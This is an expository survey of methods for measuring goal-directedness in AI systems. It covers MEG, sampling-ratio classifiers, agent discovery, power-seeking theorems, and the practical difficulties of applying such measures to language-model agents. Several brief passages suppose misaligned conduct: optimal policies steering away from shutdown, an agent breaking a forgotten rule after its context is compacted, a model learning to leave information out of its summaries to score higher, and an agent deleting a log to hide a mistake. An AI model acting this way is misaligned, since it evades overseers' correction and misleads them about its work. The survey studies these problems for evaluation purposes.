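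The targets may include what the system observes as well as what it affects. Suppose a lamp signals whether the mouse should fetch the cheese or avoid it, each half the time, and the mouse always follows the signal. The mouse scores 0 if the target is the cheese alone, because it gets the cheese only half the time, but 0.69 if the target is the lamp and the cheese together. For the same reason, MacDermott and colleagues recommend that when a system gets its goal from an instruction, the targets include that instruction.

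They also prove that if a decision affects a distant target only through some nearer variables, the score for the nearer variables is at least as high as the score for the target. The condition means that anyone who knows the nearer variables learns nothing more about the target from the decision. To prove this, they give each nearer outcome the average utility it leads to. For example, suppose a mouse has a 90% chance of surviving the winter with cheese and a 30% chance without it. A utility of 1 for survival and 0 for death then gives every policy the same expected utility as 0.9 for cheese and 0.3 for no cheese. The goal of getting cheese therefore predicts the mouse's behaviour at least as well as the goal of survival does.

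MacDermott and colleagues call such means pseudo-terminal goals. The theorem implies that a system with a goal for next week will also seem to have one for tomorrow, so a tester does not have to look arbitrarily far ahead. But the tester can't use the score to distinguish a mouse that values cheese for its own sake from one that wants to survive. Rajcic and Søgaard similarly ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese or an end to its hunger. If these outcomes always occur together in the test, the three goals get the same score, and only a test that separates them could show which one the mouse has.

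To search a large class of utility functions, MacDermott and colleagues represent the utility function with a neural network and adjust its weights and β together to improve the prediction. Prediction accuracy may then have many local maxima, and the search can stop at one below the true maximum, so the result is a lower bound. In one of their gridworld tests, the search scored lower on average than the known reward function. A low score may therefore mean that the system has no goal in the class or that the search missed it. In large environments, the tester must also estimate the soft values by sampling, so even the lower bound is approximate.

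The method also assumes that the rest of the world does not react strategically. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice racing for the same cheese, each watching the other. If one mouse steps away from the cheese, it may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell, and the other needs to know which before it can choose well. The computation needed to model such mutual reasoning grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions, so it quickly becomes impractical.

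### One goal or many

MEG measures how well the best single goal predicts a policy, and G measures how many goals the policy would serve. The table compares them for the robot that stays or switches between two squares, assuming it starts on either square with equal chance and makes a fixed number of moves. It gives MEG per move, for the best reward function of each kind, next to the earlier G scores.

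| Policy | G, rewards on squares | MEG, rewards on squares | G, rewards on transitions (γ → 1) | MEG, rewards on transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to A and remain | 2 | 0.69 | 1.42 | 0.69 |
| Go to B and remain | 2 | 0.69 | 1.42 | 0.69 |
| Always stay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Always switch | 0 | 0 | 1.17 | 0.69 |

With rewards on squares, MEG and G rank the four policies in the same order. With rewards on transitions, all four get the highest possible MEG, because each is the only optimal policy under some reward function. For "always stay", one such function gives a reward of 1 for every stay. The G of this policy is still 0, because randomly drawn rewards almost never make it optimal.

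G therefore has some built-in protection against contrived goals. With MEG, the tester must exclude them by choosing suitable targets, but does not have to decide how likely each goal is. MEG also handles random and imperfect policies without an added tolerance. But it counts only the situations that the policy reaches, so if the robot always started on A, "always stay" would get the full score even with rewards on squares.

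### Acting differently if actions had different consequences

MEG compares a policy only with chance, whereas the test by Orseau and colleagues also compares it with fixed rules. Under MEG, a clockwork mouse built to turn left would score the full 0.69 if the cheese always lay on the left. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper that inspired MEG, excludes such accidental successes by defining an agent as a system that would adopt a different policy if its actions had different effects. A firm, for example, would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to fit a pipe may block the water perfectly, but it would not grow if the pipe were wider.

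In one example, a mouse stands on ice between two squares. It slips the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse chooses right, it finds the cheese 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% of the time, and if it chooses left, 30%. An experimenter then moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, or makes the ice so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way. If the mouse switches to choosing left after learning about the change over repeated trials, it was choosing its direction in order to get the cheese.

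Kenton and colleagues turn this into a procedure. They pair each variable in the causal model with a mechanism, which describes how the variable depends on its causes. The experimenter changes one mechanism at a time and checks whether the system's decision rule changes in response. The experimenter then cuts causal links to distinguish ends from means. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, so position mattered to it only as a means. If the mouse's choice no longer affects anything, it stops adapting altogether, whereas a process that responds for some other reason would keep responding.

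This procedure provably identifies decisions and utilities correctly under strong assumptions. Agents must always act optimally and be able to respond to each change, and the experimenter must be able to set every mechanism at will. Another assumption excludes the case where a human and a robot assistant share the same utility. In that case, the procedure wrongly merges them into one agent. The result also depends on which variables the model includes. If the model omits the real goal, the procedure labels the means to that goal as goals.

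A thermostat fails the test because it would not act differently if its actions had different consequences. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives the example of a thermostat connected to an air conditioner instead of a heater, which turns on the cooling whenever the room gets cold and makes it colder still. Kenton and colleagues argue that the thermostat together with its design process counts as an agent, since its designers would have built it differently had they known about the air conditioner. Similarly, they count a reinforcement learning training process as an agent because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment, but the finished policy usually is not an agent because it no longer changes. A language model with fixed weights is a less clear case, since a tester can describe new consequences in its prompt and see whether it acts differently.

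MacDermott and colleagues object that the procedure gives only a yes-or-no answer and is too theoretical to apply. They also show that one can describe the same causal system with or without mechanism variables. The procedure finds an agent only when the description includes them, while MEG gives the same score either way. But MEG may change when circumstances do, and they suggest that future work compute it under deliberate changes to the environment.

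A system can adapt to every change without revealing its goal. *Math for AI safety* describes a theorem by Richens and Everitt that applies when the tester already knows the agent's utility. If the agent performs nearly optimally under a wide enough range of changes, the tester can infer from its choices roughly how the agent believes the world works. A tester who doesn't know the utility can't recover both the goal and the beliefs from behaviour alone, because many combinations of the two lead to the same actions. For example, a mouse that walks away from cheese may dislike cheese, or it may want the cheese but be wrong about where the cheese is.

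## Experiments in small environments

Xu and Rivera first tested the sampling ratio, G, in 10,000 random worlds small enough for a computer to solve. Each world had ten states, four actions per state and a discount factor of 0.9. Transitions were deterministic, and every state had at least one self-loop, an action that leaves the system where it is. In half of the worlds, they put random rewards on a random number of transitions and calculated an optimal policy (USS). In the other half, they picked every action at random (UPS). They then trained classifiers to tell the two kinds of policy apart.

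A policy's list of actions and a full map of its world together contain all the information a classifier could need, but a classifier couldn't use them without more processing. Xu and Rivera therefore computed summaries by hand. The most useful was whether the policy stays put in a state (a self-loop). It was followed by the number of "out-arrows", which counts the states directly reachable from each state the policy visits, and then by the number of steps before the policy starts to repeat itself. Combining the summaries raised accuracy by only one to four percentage points. A small neural network did no better than logistic regression, which adds up weighted features. Policies with many self-loops looked random, and those with many out-arrows looked optimal. Using URS instead of USS gave roughly the same results.

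Self-loops are informative because random policies tend to use more of them than far-sighted optimal policies do. A random policy stays put in at least a quarter of the states on average, or 2.5 out of ten. If every state can reach every other, a sufficiently far-sighted optimal policy heads for the best loop from any starting state, so it uses at most one self-loop. "Always stay" scored only 0.12 in the two-square world at the same discount factor because it stays in both squares, even though one is usually better.

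### Keeping options open

The choice of features came from work on power-seeking. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define the power of a state as the average reward per step that an optimal system could collect from there on, taken over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here V\* is the highest total discounted reward obtainable from state *s*, and subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for already being there. If each square's reward is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, a robot locked on one square has a POWER of 1/2, the average of a single draw. A robot that can settle on either of two squares has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. On the two-by-two grid, POWER approaches 4/5 as γ approaches 1.

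Turner and colleagues prove that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. Suppose going left leads to one resting place and going right leads to a choice of two. If a reward function makes left the better choice, swapping the reward of the left resting place with that of one on the right makes right the better choice. So at least half of the ways to rearrange the rewards favour going right, apart from ties. A similar argument shows that when only the long-run average reward matters, optimal policies tend not to end up in any particular self-loop, such as being shut down.

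Xu and Rivera find that policies with a high G have few self-loops and many out-arrows, and conclude that G is connected to power-seeking. The theorems describe optimal policies for varied reward functions, and URS and USS produce such policies. The correlation therefore confirms the theory in these random worlds, but it is not independent evidence that a high G indicates a tendency to seek power. The theorem about self-loops also applies to each loop individually. If rewards attach to states and every state allows staying, a far-sighted optimal policy still ends up staying somewhere.

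The action more likely to be optimal can also be the one that leads to less power. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes an environment where one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with 2/3, yet the second action is twice as likely to be optimal. The same numbers arise if a robot outside a house can enter either the hall or the back room. From the hall, it can rest there or go on to the back room, which contains two other resting places and has no way back. Entering the hall keeps all three resting places available, but it is a detour unless the hall is the best of them, which happens a third of the time.

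### Worlds with less structure

The signal almost disappeared when Xu and Rivera made the worlds less regular. They let each action lead to every state with randomly chosen probabilities, drew 10,000 reward functions and solved for the optimal policy for each one. No policy was optimal more than three times, and sparser rewards made no difference. Deterministic worlds with randomly chosen next states gave a similar but slightly weaker result. Turner and colleagues had warned that irregular randomness makes their symmetry conditions hard to satisfy.

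A likely reason is that when every action can lead to almost any state, all actions have similar long-term consequences and differ mainly in their immediate reward. This resembles the case of γ = 0 with independent rewards on transitions, where every policy scores exactly 1.

However, counting repeats is a crude check. With ten states and four actions, there are about a million policies. If all were equally likely, the most common one would usually come up twice in 10,000 draws. If only a tenth of them were ever optimal, with each of those scoring 10 and the rest 0, the most common one would still usually come up only three times. The result therefore rules out a few policies dominating, but G could still differ considerably between policies.

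The classifiers also failed to tell USS policies from URS policies in the structured worlds. This is expected because the number of rewarded transitions was equally likely to be anything from one to all of them, so a typical "sparse" reward function still rewarded about half. If USS and URS are about equally likely to produce each policy, the ratio of the two probabilities is close to 1, and even an ideal classifier can do little better than guess. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about sparsity.

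### Driving a taxi

Taxi is a standard test problem for reinforcement learning, in which a taxi on a five-by-five grid must pick up a passenger and deliver them to one of four places. It has 500 states and six actions (four moves, picking up and dropping off), which allows about 10^389 deterministic policies. The usual reward is +20 for a correct delivery, −10 for an illegal attempt to pick up or drop off, and −1 for any other step.

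Xu and Rivera could not sample optimal policies evenly here, so they trained policies with Q-learning, which fills in a table with an estimate of the future reward for each action in each state. The policy takes the action with the highest estimate. They trained 50 policies on random rewards in every state (URS) and 50 on random rewards in 1% of the states (USS), for 10,000 episodes each. The classifiers were graph neural networks, which pass information between neighbouring states. They received only the policies, not the tables, because the numbers in the USS tables were generally much smaller and the classifiers could have used that to tell the two groups apart.

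The classifiers learned to separate the two sets well. Xu and Rivera then gave them policies of other kinds:

- Policies trained on Taxi's usual reward looked strongly like URS policies. That counts as goal-directed in a comparison with UPS, but as not sparse in a comparison with USS. Xu and Rivera had thought the fairly sparse taxi reward might raise the rating for sparsity. They suggest that it did not because a taxi can earn the delivery reward only once, whereas the USS policies could return to a rewarded state again and again.
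- Policies that used Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible futures before each move, got roughly the same ratings with less confidence. Less accurate classifiers tended to rate them lower than the policies they were built from.
- Policies from which the researchers had removed about half of the self-loops looked even more like URS policies than intact ones did. This surprised Xu and Rivera, because a policy that is nearly optimal for rewards on states should want to stay in the good ones.

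The taxi policies in the comparison with UPS had trained for only ten episodes. Taxi normally stops an episode after 200 steps, so these policies had taken at most 2,000 steps, fewer than the 3,000 entries in their tables. They can hardly have learned to deliver passengers reliably. If the classifiers rate such policies as strongly goal-directed, they may be detecting traces of Q-learning rather than competent pursuit of a goal. Xu and Rivera tried to prevent this by including tree-search policies in half of the training data, but this meant that tree search was no longer entirely new to the classifiers.

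### Damaged policies

In the most informative test, the researchers damaged policies by changing 70 to 80 of each policy's actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops. The damaged policies were incoherent by the standard of *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, since no set of values for distant outcomes could explain their choices. In a first version of the experiment, also from 2024, the researchers wrote that the ratings of intact, tree-search and damaged policies matched their intuitions. In the later paper, damaged policies scored about the same as intact ones.

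| | First version | Later paper |
|---|---|---|
| Policies meant to be more goal-directed | Trained on rewards in terminal states only | Trained on rewards in 1% of states |
| Comparison policies | URS | URS |
| Training of both sets | 1,000 episodes | 10,000 episodes |
| Rating of policies trained on the usual taxi reward | Sparse up to about 10,000 episodes, then declining | Not sparse, however long the training |
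| Rating of damaged policies | As the researchers expected | About the same as intact policies |
| Researchers' verdict | Matches intuition | Inconclusive |

Classifiers in both versions had similarly low error on their own test data, but they disagreed about ordinary taxi policies. Low error therefore shows only that a classifier can separate its two training sets. The designs differ in both where the rewards were and how long the policies trained, so the results do not show which difference caused the disagreement. Even within the later design, putting rewards in 10% of the states instead of 1% moved all the ratings towards USS.

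Xu and Rivera further changed the damaged policies by swapping the actions in pairs throughout, so that the taxi drove north instead of south, drove east instead of west, and dropped off instead of picking up. The rating still did not change, which makes the later result look worse. They concluded that the classifiers were measuring something like how often a policy stays put, which the swap mostly preserves. A policy that drives the opposite way everywhere should match its original in G only by coincidence, so the problem is more than a disagreement about what coherence means.

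Xu and Rivera also questioned the coherence standard itself. They measured how far a Q-table departs from the Bellman equation with no immediate reward, on which that standard rests. This gap grew during training, although one might expect a better policy to be more coherent. A Q-table usually starts with zeros, which gives a gap of zero, and in a fully trained table the gap equals the size of the immediate reward, which averages about 4 over all entries. The gap therefore has to grow whether or not training makes the policy more coherent. Its growth reflects the rewards the taxi earns along the way, which the coherence standard excludes.

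The decline beyond 10,000 episodes in the first version worried the researchers. The comparison policies had trained for only 1,000 episodes, so a tester might need about as much computing power to classify a system as its developers used to train it. The later classifiers gave steady ratings at every length of training beyond a trivial one, and Xu and Rivera took this as a sign that short training runs might be enough. But all these ratings were close to zero, so the classifiers may simply have been insensitive to training.

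### A pole that never returns to the same position

The researchers also tried CartPole, where a cart moves left or right to balance a pole. Its state consists of the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rate of turning. Because these vary continuously, the system almost never returns to exactly the same state, so giving random rewards to individual states amounts to drawing a new random number at every step. A policy therefore cannot learn to go back to a good state, and sparse rewards become indistinguishable from dense ones.

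The obvious fix is to divide the continuous range into cells and give each cell a reward, which the researchers suggested but did not try. Ten cells for each of the four quantities would give 10,000 states, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of quantities. The tester must also choose the cell size, which determines whether two slightly different positions count as the same state.

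### A walk along a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG, which measures how well a goal predicts a policy, in CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns. The system starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without stepping onto the cliff along the top row. At each step, the wind has a 30% chance of pushing it one square further up than its chosen move would. The goal square gives a reward of +10, the cliff squares −10 and all others −1.

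In one experiment, the researchers added noise by making the policy act at random some of the time. MEG for the true reward function was 2.4 with 10% noise, 0.95 with 30% and 0.20 with 50%. The "unknown-utility" score, for the best reward function that a neural-network search could find, was much higher at the same noise levels: 26.1, 11.0 and 2.9. Both scores were close to zero at 70% noise, as they should be for a mostly random policy.

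A policy with no noise scored 37.8 for the same reward function, so acting at random one time in ten removed more than nine tenths of the score. This is probably because MEG's comparison policies make an error less often the more reward it loses, while the noisy policy is as likely to step off the cliff as to waste a move. No single level of rationality fits both kinds of error. The search can choose a reward function that penalizes falling less, which would explain why its score drops less. A low MEG for a known goal may therefore reflect an unusual pattern of mistakes rather than weak pursuit of the goal.

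The other experiment made the task easier by extending the goal from one square to as many as four. The policies were optimal in every case.

| Squares in the goal region | MEG, true reward function | MEG, unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The overall fall is another case where success at an easy task is weak evidence of a goal, although the slight rise at four squares does not fit this explanation. The unknown-utility score stayed high because the optimal policy always heads for the nearest goal squares. A reward function that covers only those squares predicts the policy's path better than the true reward function does, and fewer policies do well on this narrower function.

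This makes the unknown-utility score hard to interpret. A system that aims for any of four squares looks as though it aims for only one part of the region. Rajcic and Søgaard raise the same problem when they ask whether a mouse wants one piece of cheese or any cheese. In CliffWorld, the search can return the narrower goal even when the designers know the broader one is correct. A tester could distinguish the two goals by blocking the nearest squares and checking whether the system goes to the others after retraining or replanning.

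### No independent standard

Xu and Rivera knew which procedure had produced each policy in their training data, but nobody knows how goal-directed each policy was. They did not want to use task success as a substitute, because that would assume that training produces goal-directed policies, which they wanted to find out. They relied instead on the classifiers' accuracy and on test cases that seemed intuitively clear.

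Those intuitions can conflict. In the random worlds, having few self-loops counted as a sign of goal-directedness, which suggests that removing self-loops from a taxi policy would raise its rating. But if a good policy stays where the rewards are, removing them should lower its rating. There is also no agreement on whether tree search makes policies more goal-directed. Xu and Rivera guessed that it would, but Orseau and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's policy network, which plays Go well without any search. They think "it wants to win" describes the network far more simply than a list of its weights does.

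Testers can at least check whether a classifier estimates G correctly. A world with five states and three actions has only 243 policies, so a computer could solve it for a million random reward functions and count how often each policy is optimal. If the classifier's estimates didn't match these counts, they would be wrong by G's own definition, however goal-directedness itself is defined. MEG can also be calculated in worlds this small, which would show where the two measures differ. The experiments so far don't allow that comparison because they tested G and MEG in different environments.

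Agreement between the measures would still not prove that either captures goal-directedness. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that no measurement could capture it, because any score describes only the fit between a system and the formal model the tester chose. They accept that such scores may be useful in suitable settings, but would rather watch systems in realistic simulations for specific behaviour, such as persistence when circumstances change. This suggests a more practical test of G and MEG, which is whether policies with high scores recover from obstacles more often than equally capable policies with low scores. If they did, the scores would be useful even without an agreed definition of goal-directedness.

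Testers can also get a firmer standard by specifying the goal in advance. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives a language model the goal of reaching a marked square in a fully visible grid, where standard algorithms can find the optimal policy. The tester then knows what successful pursuit would look like, but only for a goal the tester supplied.

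## What counts as a state and an action in a language model

In a gridworld, the states are squares and the actions are moves, so a tester has little to decide. When a language model repairs a company's software, an action could be any one of the thousands of tokens it writes, a whole message, a command sent to a tool, or finishing the job or giving up. The state could be the text in the model's context, the files on the company's computers, or both. The tester has to choose definitions of both before calculating G or MEG, and the choice can change the score more than a thousandfold.

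### Four candidate actions

Researchers who train language models by reinforcement learning also have to choose what counts as a state and an action. In a token-level MDP, each token is an action, the state is the prompt plus all the tokens so far, and each transition appends the new token. In a turn-level MDP, the action is a whole response and the state is everything that came before it. *Turn-PPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares the two.

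If each token counts as an action, the tester can examine every choice the model makes, including those in its reasoning. For a model with public weights, the tester can also read the exact probability of each option. But few of these choices matter to any goal. "The file is missing" and "I can't find the file" use different tokens but mean the same thing, and *Stratagem* (2026) points out that a meaningful unit of reasoning spans many tokens. Steps also become uneven when the model uses tools, because most steps add one token to the text but the step after a tool call adds the tool's entire output. Li and colleagues argue that this unevenness makes it harder to learn how much each state is worth. Their turn-level method trained models better than the token-level version on an online-shopping simulator and a box-pushing puzzle, though the better unit for training may not be the best one for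 detecting goals.

A whole message can be a refusal, a plan or a request for permission, so a tester who treats messages as actions can ask whether the model sought approval before it deleted something. But a model rarely writes the same long message twice, so the tester has to sort messages into categories. These categories become the actions, and the measurement loses any difference between messages in the same category. The meaning of "turn" also varies. Li and colleagues end a turn when the environment replies, while *Thinking*, Anthropic's guide for developers, counts a whole loop of tool calls and results as one turn. A job with 50 tool calls could therefore be 50 turns under the first definition and one under the second.

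Tool calls are the points where the model's text affects something outside the conversation. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of a text adventure in which a model writes "go south", and nothing happens in the game until the command is complete. If there are only a few tools, the same calls recur and a tester can count them. Counting only tool calls as actions leaves out what the model writes to people, although a model could pursue a goal entirely by persuading them. A short list of tools can also group together very different actions, since "run a shell command" covers both listing files and erasing them. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) uses a turn-level MDP for the interaction and a token-level MDP inside each turn.

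A tester can also treat the finished task as a single action that either succeeds or fails. The result is easy to record and is often what users care about, but it doesn't show how the model reached it. A program may pass its tests because the model solved the problem or because the model copied the answer. Treating the task as one action also removes any sign of planning. As *SeeUPO* (2026) explains, an interaction with only one turn reduces to a contextual bandit, a problem in which the system sees a situation, chooses once and faces no later decisions.

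G shows how much this can lose. If every outcome of every task has its own random reward, all policies score exactly 1, as they do when γ = 0 and transitions have independent rewards. Suppose instead that "success" and "failure" have the same two rewards in all of ten tasks. Always succeeding is then optimal in half of all draws, and since there are 2^10 policies, it scores 2^10/2 = 512. Always failing gets the same score.

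### How the choice changes the score

The highest possible MEG is the sum of the logarithms of the number of options at each decision, so it depends on what counts as an action. If each token is an action, a job in which a model writes 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has a maximum of 1,000 × ln 100,000, or about 11,500 nats. If the same job is treated as 50 tool calls with 20 options each, the maximum is 50 × ln 20, or about 150 nats. If it is treated as one task that succeeds or fails, the maximum is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

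The maximum falls when the tester treats different texts as the same action, for example by counting only which tool the model chooses. Grouping tokens into longer units does not by itself lower the maximum. There are 100,000^1,000 possible messages of 1,000 tokens, and the natural logarithm of that number is again about 11,500.

Dividing each score by its maximum does not solve the problem. Suppose a model must choose one of 20 tools, only one of which serves the goal, and calling each tool takes one particular sequence of five tokens. The table gives MEG for that goal in nats, with the percentage of the maximum in brackets.

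| Model's behaviour | Action = tool call | Action = token |
|---|---|---|
| Always calls the right tool | 3.0 (100%) | 57.6 (100%) |
| Calls the right tool 80% of the time | 1.9 (64%) | 45.6 (79%) |
| Picks one of the 20 tools at random | 0 (0%) | 2.7 (5%) |

At the token level, even the model that picks tools at random gets a positive score, because five random tokens almost never form a valid tool call. Perfect behaviour scores 57.6 nats, of which only 3.0 come from choosing the right tool and the rest from writing a valid call.

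The meaning of the discount factor γ also depends on what counts as an action, and this affects G. With γ = 0.99 per tool call, a reward at the end of 50 calls keeps about 60% of its value. If γ applies to each token instead and the job takes 1,000 tokens, the reward keeps about 0.004%. A tester who applies a familiar value of γ to each token would test only for goals a few sentences ahead.

MacDermott and colleagues warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would not be very insightful. If the tester allows every utility function over the text, one of them rewards exactly what the model writes, so a deterministic policy always gets the maximum score. A model that always wrote the same 1,000-token recipe would score about 11,500 nats, but this would not be good evidence that it is strongly goal-directed.

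Adding randomness does not make the measure more useful. There is always a utility function whose soft-optimal policy matches the model's own probabilities, and the score is then the maximum minus the entropy of the model's text. If each token carries one nat of randomness on average, the score is about 10,500. The operator could raise the score by lowering the temperature, so it mainly measures how repeatable the text is. The same construction works whenever the state includes the model's own words, which is one reason to be careful with rewards over text.

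### The text, the world, or both

The simplest choice of state is the text in the context. It satisfies the Markov condition because the model receives nothing else, and a tester can save it and return to it later. But the text normally only grows, so the model never returns to an earlier state. The decision problem is then a tree whose branches do not rejoin, so every policy passes Wentworth's check for contradictions. Self-loops, the most useful clue in Xu and Rivera's random worlds, cannot occur.

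Different sequences of actions can lead to the same state in the external environment. For example, a model can create a file and then delete it, which returns the file system to its earlier state. Many things people would call goals, such as a repaired program or a booked flight, are also states of the world outside the text. But the model usually sees only part of that world. In the text adventure, it reads that it is standing in front of a garden and learns nothing about the other rooms. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* treats such tasks as partially observable MDPs, in which the system receives observations instead of the true state. MacDermott and colleagues' definition of MEG covers these problems, but their algorithms are for fully observable MDPs.

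A model's action in a given external state also depends on what the model has already read. Searching an empty folder is sensible the first time, but repeating the search is wasteful even though the folder has not changed. A tester therefore needs to know both the state of the environment and the text in the context to judge the model's action.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* avoids the problem by giving the model the whole current grid before each move, so the text contains everything about the environment that matters for the next step. The researchers also tried hiding squares until the model came within three squares of them, and included the history of earlier moves in the context. Both the small model under study and the more powerful GPT-5.1-Thinking backtracked needlessly and walked towards dead ends they had already seen.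 A tester would need the history to identify these mistakes, because walking towards a dead end can be reasonable exploration if the model hasn't seen it yet. The researchers suspected that the cause was a lack of ability rather than weak pursuit of the goal, and left partial observation to later work.

### Reasoning that the tester cannot read

Many developers hide part of the text state. Anthropic's developer interface, for example, never returns a model's raw reasoning. It returns a summary written by a different model or, by default on recent models, no readable reasoning. Users cannot turn reasoning off on the company's most capable models, including Claude Fable 5.2. They receive an encrypted copy of the reasoning, which they send back with the next request so the model can continue from it.

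Anthropic now checks that this copy of the reasoning comes back with the same instructions, tools and earlier messages that produced it. If anything has changed, the request fails, unless the developer has chosen to have the software remove the reasoning instead. A tester can therefore run a model repeatedly from the same state, but can't keep its reasoning and alter one fact to see whether its next action changes. This rules out the most direct way to apply Kenton and colleagues' test of whether a system adapts when the consequences of its actions change.

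The reasoning may also disappear from the model's context. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide written for GPT-5.5 and related models, tells developers to keep reasoning in the context during a series of tool calls, but says it is discarded between the steps of an ordinary conversation. A tester can read the raw reasoning of OpenAI's open gpt-oss models, but OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells developers to drop it once the model has given a final answer and the conversation moves on. A tester who saved all the reasoning would know about plans that the model could no longer consult.

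### Summaries that replace the history

A long job can produce more text than fits in a model's context. The software around the model then usually asks it to summarise its work, deletes the history and lets it continue from the summary. Developers call this compaction. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) points out that the summary is the only record the model has of the deleted history.

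*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined what such summaries leave out. Agents had to rebuild existing programs from scratch under three rules: no copying of the original, no internet access, and no code derived from the original. The goal survived compaction, and the agents could check their progress by rereading their files. But on average about one of the three rules was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. These figures come from only two programs, and another language model judged which rules were missing. In records of real coding sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to avoid roughly six times as often as it dropped descriptions of what to build.

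Suppose an agent's summary of its history leaves out the rule against using the internet, and the agent then downloads the original program. Someone who reads the full history would conclude that the agent cares more about finishing the task than about the rule, but the rule was no longer in the agent's context. A tester who treats the full history as the state can therefore mistake lost information for a different goal.

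A summary can also be good enough for one purpose but not another. *Learning to Decide with Just Enough* (2025) includes a summary in the state of an MDP and formally defines when it contains enough context for good decisions. In Salle and colleagues' study, triggering compaction earlier or later made no measurable difference to task performance for the two models with the largest contexts. Their summaries were apparently enough for doing the tasks, but may not have been enough for following the rules.

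Writing the summary is a decision, since it determines what the model will know later. *CompactionRL* (2026) trains a model to write summaries together with the rest of its behaviour and rewards both. A model trained this way might learn to leave out information that would keep it from scoring highly. A test that treats summaries as part of the environment would not detect such omissions as the model's choices.

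### Estimating the policy

Temperature changes some models' policies more than others'. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at software repairs and compared the same models at different temperatures. With one set of tools, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at a temperature of 1 and 20.4% at 0. Devstral-2 got almost the same result at 0.2 and 0. There is no general way to correct results from one temperature to another, so a tester should use the temperature at which people will run the system.

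A model's behaviour is not deterministic even at temperature 0, because rounding errors and the way servers group requests can change which token scores highest. In one case, two runs at temperature 0 were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and failed the task, while the second searched a whole directory and succeeded.

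With public weights, it may seem that the tester can simply read the probability of each action from the model. This fails when the model reasons first. By the end of its reasoning it has usually settled on an action, so the probability of the final action token is close to 1. The probability the tester wants is an average over all the reasoning the model might have produced:

P(action | prompt) = Σ P(reasoning | prompt) × P(action | prompt, reasoning),

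where the sum runs over all possible chains of reasoning. Suppose that 70% of a model's chains end in a decision to go up and 30% in a decision to go right. After any one chain, the probability of the chosen move is nearly 1, but the policy for that square is 70% up and 30% right. Both descriptions are correct. The first includes the reasoning in the state and the second does not.

For this reason, the researchers behind *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* counted how often the model chose each move. They ran it ten times on each grid at a temperature of 0.7. To estimate an action's probability *p* to within a margin *m* with 95% confidence, a tester needs roughly

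n = p(1 − p) × (1.96/m)²

independent runs from the same state.

| True probability of the action | Within 10 percentage points | Within 5 points | Within 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97 runs | 385 runs | 9,604 runs |
| 90% | 35 runs | 139 runs | 3,458 runs |

With ten runs, the margin of error for an action with a probability of 50% is about 31 percentage points. Rare actions are even harder to measure. An action that never occurs in ten runs could still have a probability as high as 26% at the same level of confidence. A tester needs about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-thousand action at least once. This matters for safety because the most worrying actions, such as deleting a log to hide a mistake, may be rare.

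These numbers apply to a single state, and runs that start from the same state soon diverge. For DeepSWE-preview at a temperature of 1, half of the pairs of runs had diverged by the fifth token. The runs may therefore visit each later state only once, and a policy estimated from one visit always looks deterministic. To get more visits, the tester can group similar states or restart the model many times from a saved state. Restarting also requires restoring the files and the rest of the environment.

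Averages over many tasks need fewer runs per task. With the typical variation that Bjarnason and colleagues observed, a tester needs to run each agent through their 500 tasks about nine times to detect a difference of two percentage points in success rate, and 36 times to detect a difference of one point. MEG for a known goal has a similar advantage, because the tester can use recorded runs in place of the policy and does not have to estimate the model's own probabilities in every state.

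MEG is still sensitive to early differences. MacDermott and colleagues note that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if they differ in the first state and then spend their time in different parts of the environment. For a language model, even the wording of the first sentence can have this effect.

### Where the agent ends

The tester must also decide which system counts as the agent. If the agent includes the software that samples each token, it has a stochastic policy over tokens. If it is only the weights, it is close to a fixed function that outputs a list of probabilities.

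Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that any measurement of agency depends on such choices, which together they call a reference frame. The frame consists of a boundary around the agent, a set of variables for deciding whether the agent causes its own actions, a principle for what counts as a meaningful goal, and a decision about which changes in behaviour count as adapting. In one of their examples, a learning program built on a neural network, the boundary can include the program's random number generator and the whole network, or only the last few layers. Earlier work they cite shows that even the optimal policy can depend on where the boundary lies.

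For a language model, a wider boundary around the agent includes the prompt as well as the weights. The same model may bargain hard under one prompt and concede everything under another, so a test under one prompt measures only that combination of weights and prompt. To score the weights alone, the tester would have to average over many prompts and decide how often each one occurs.

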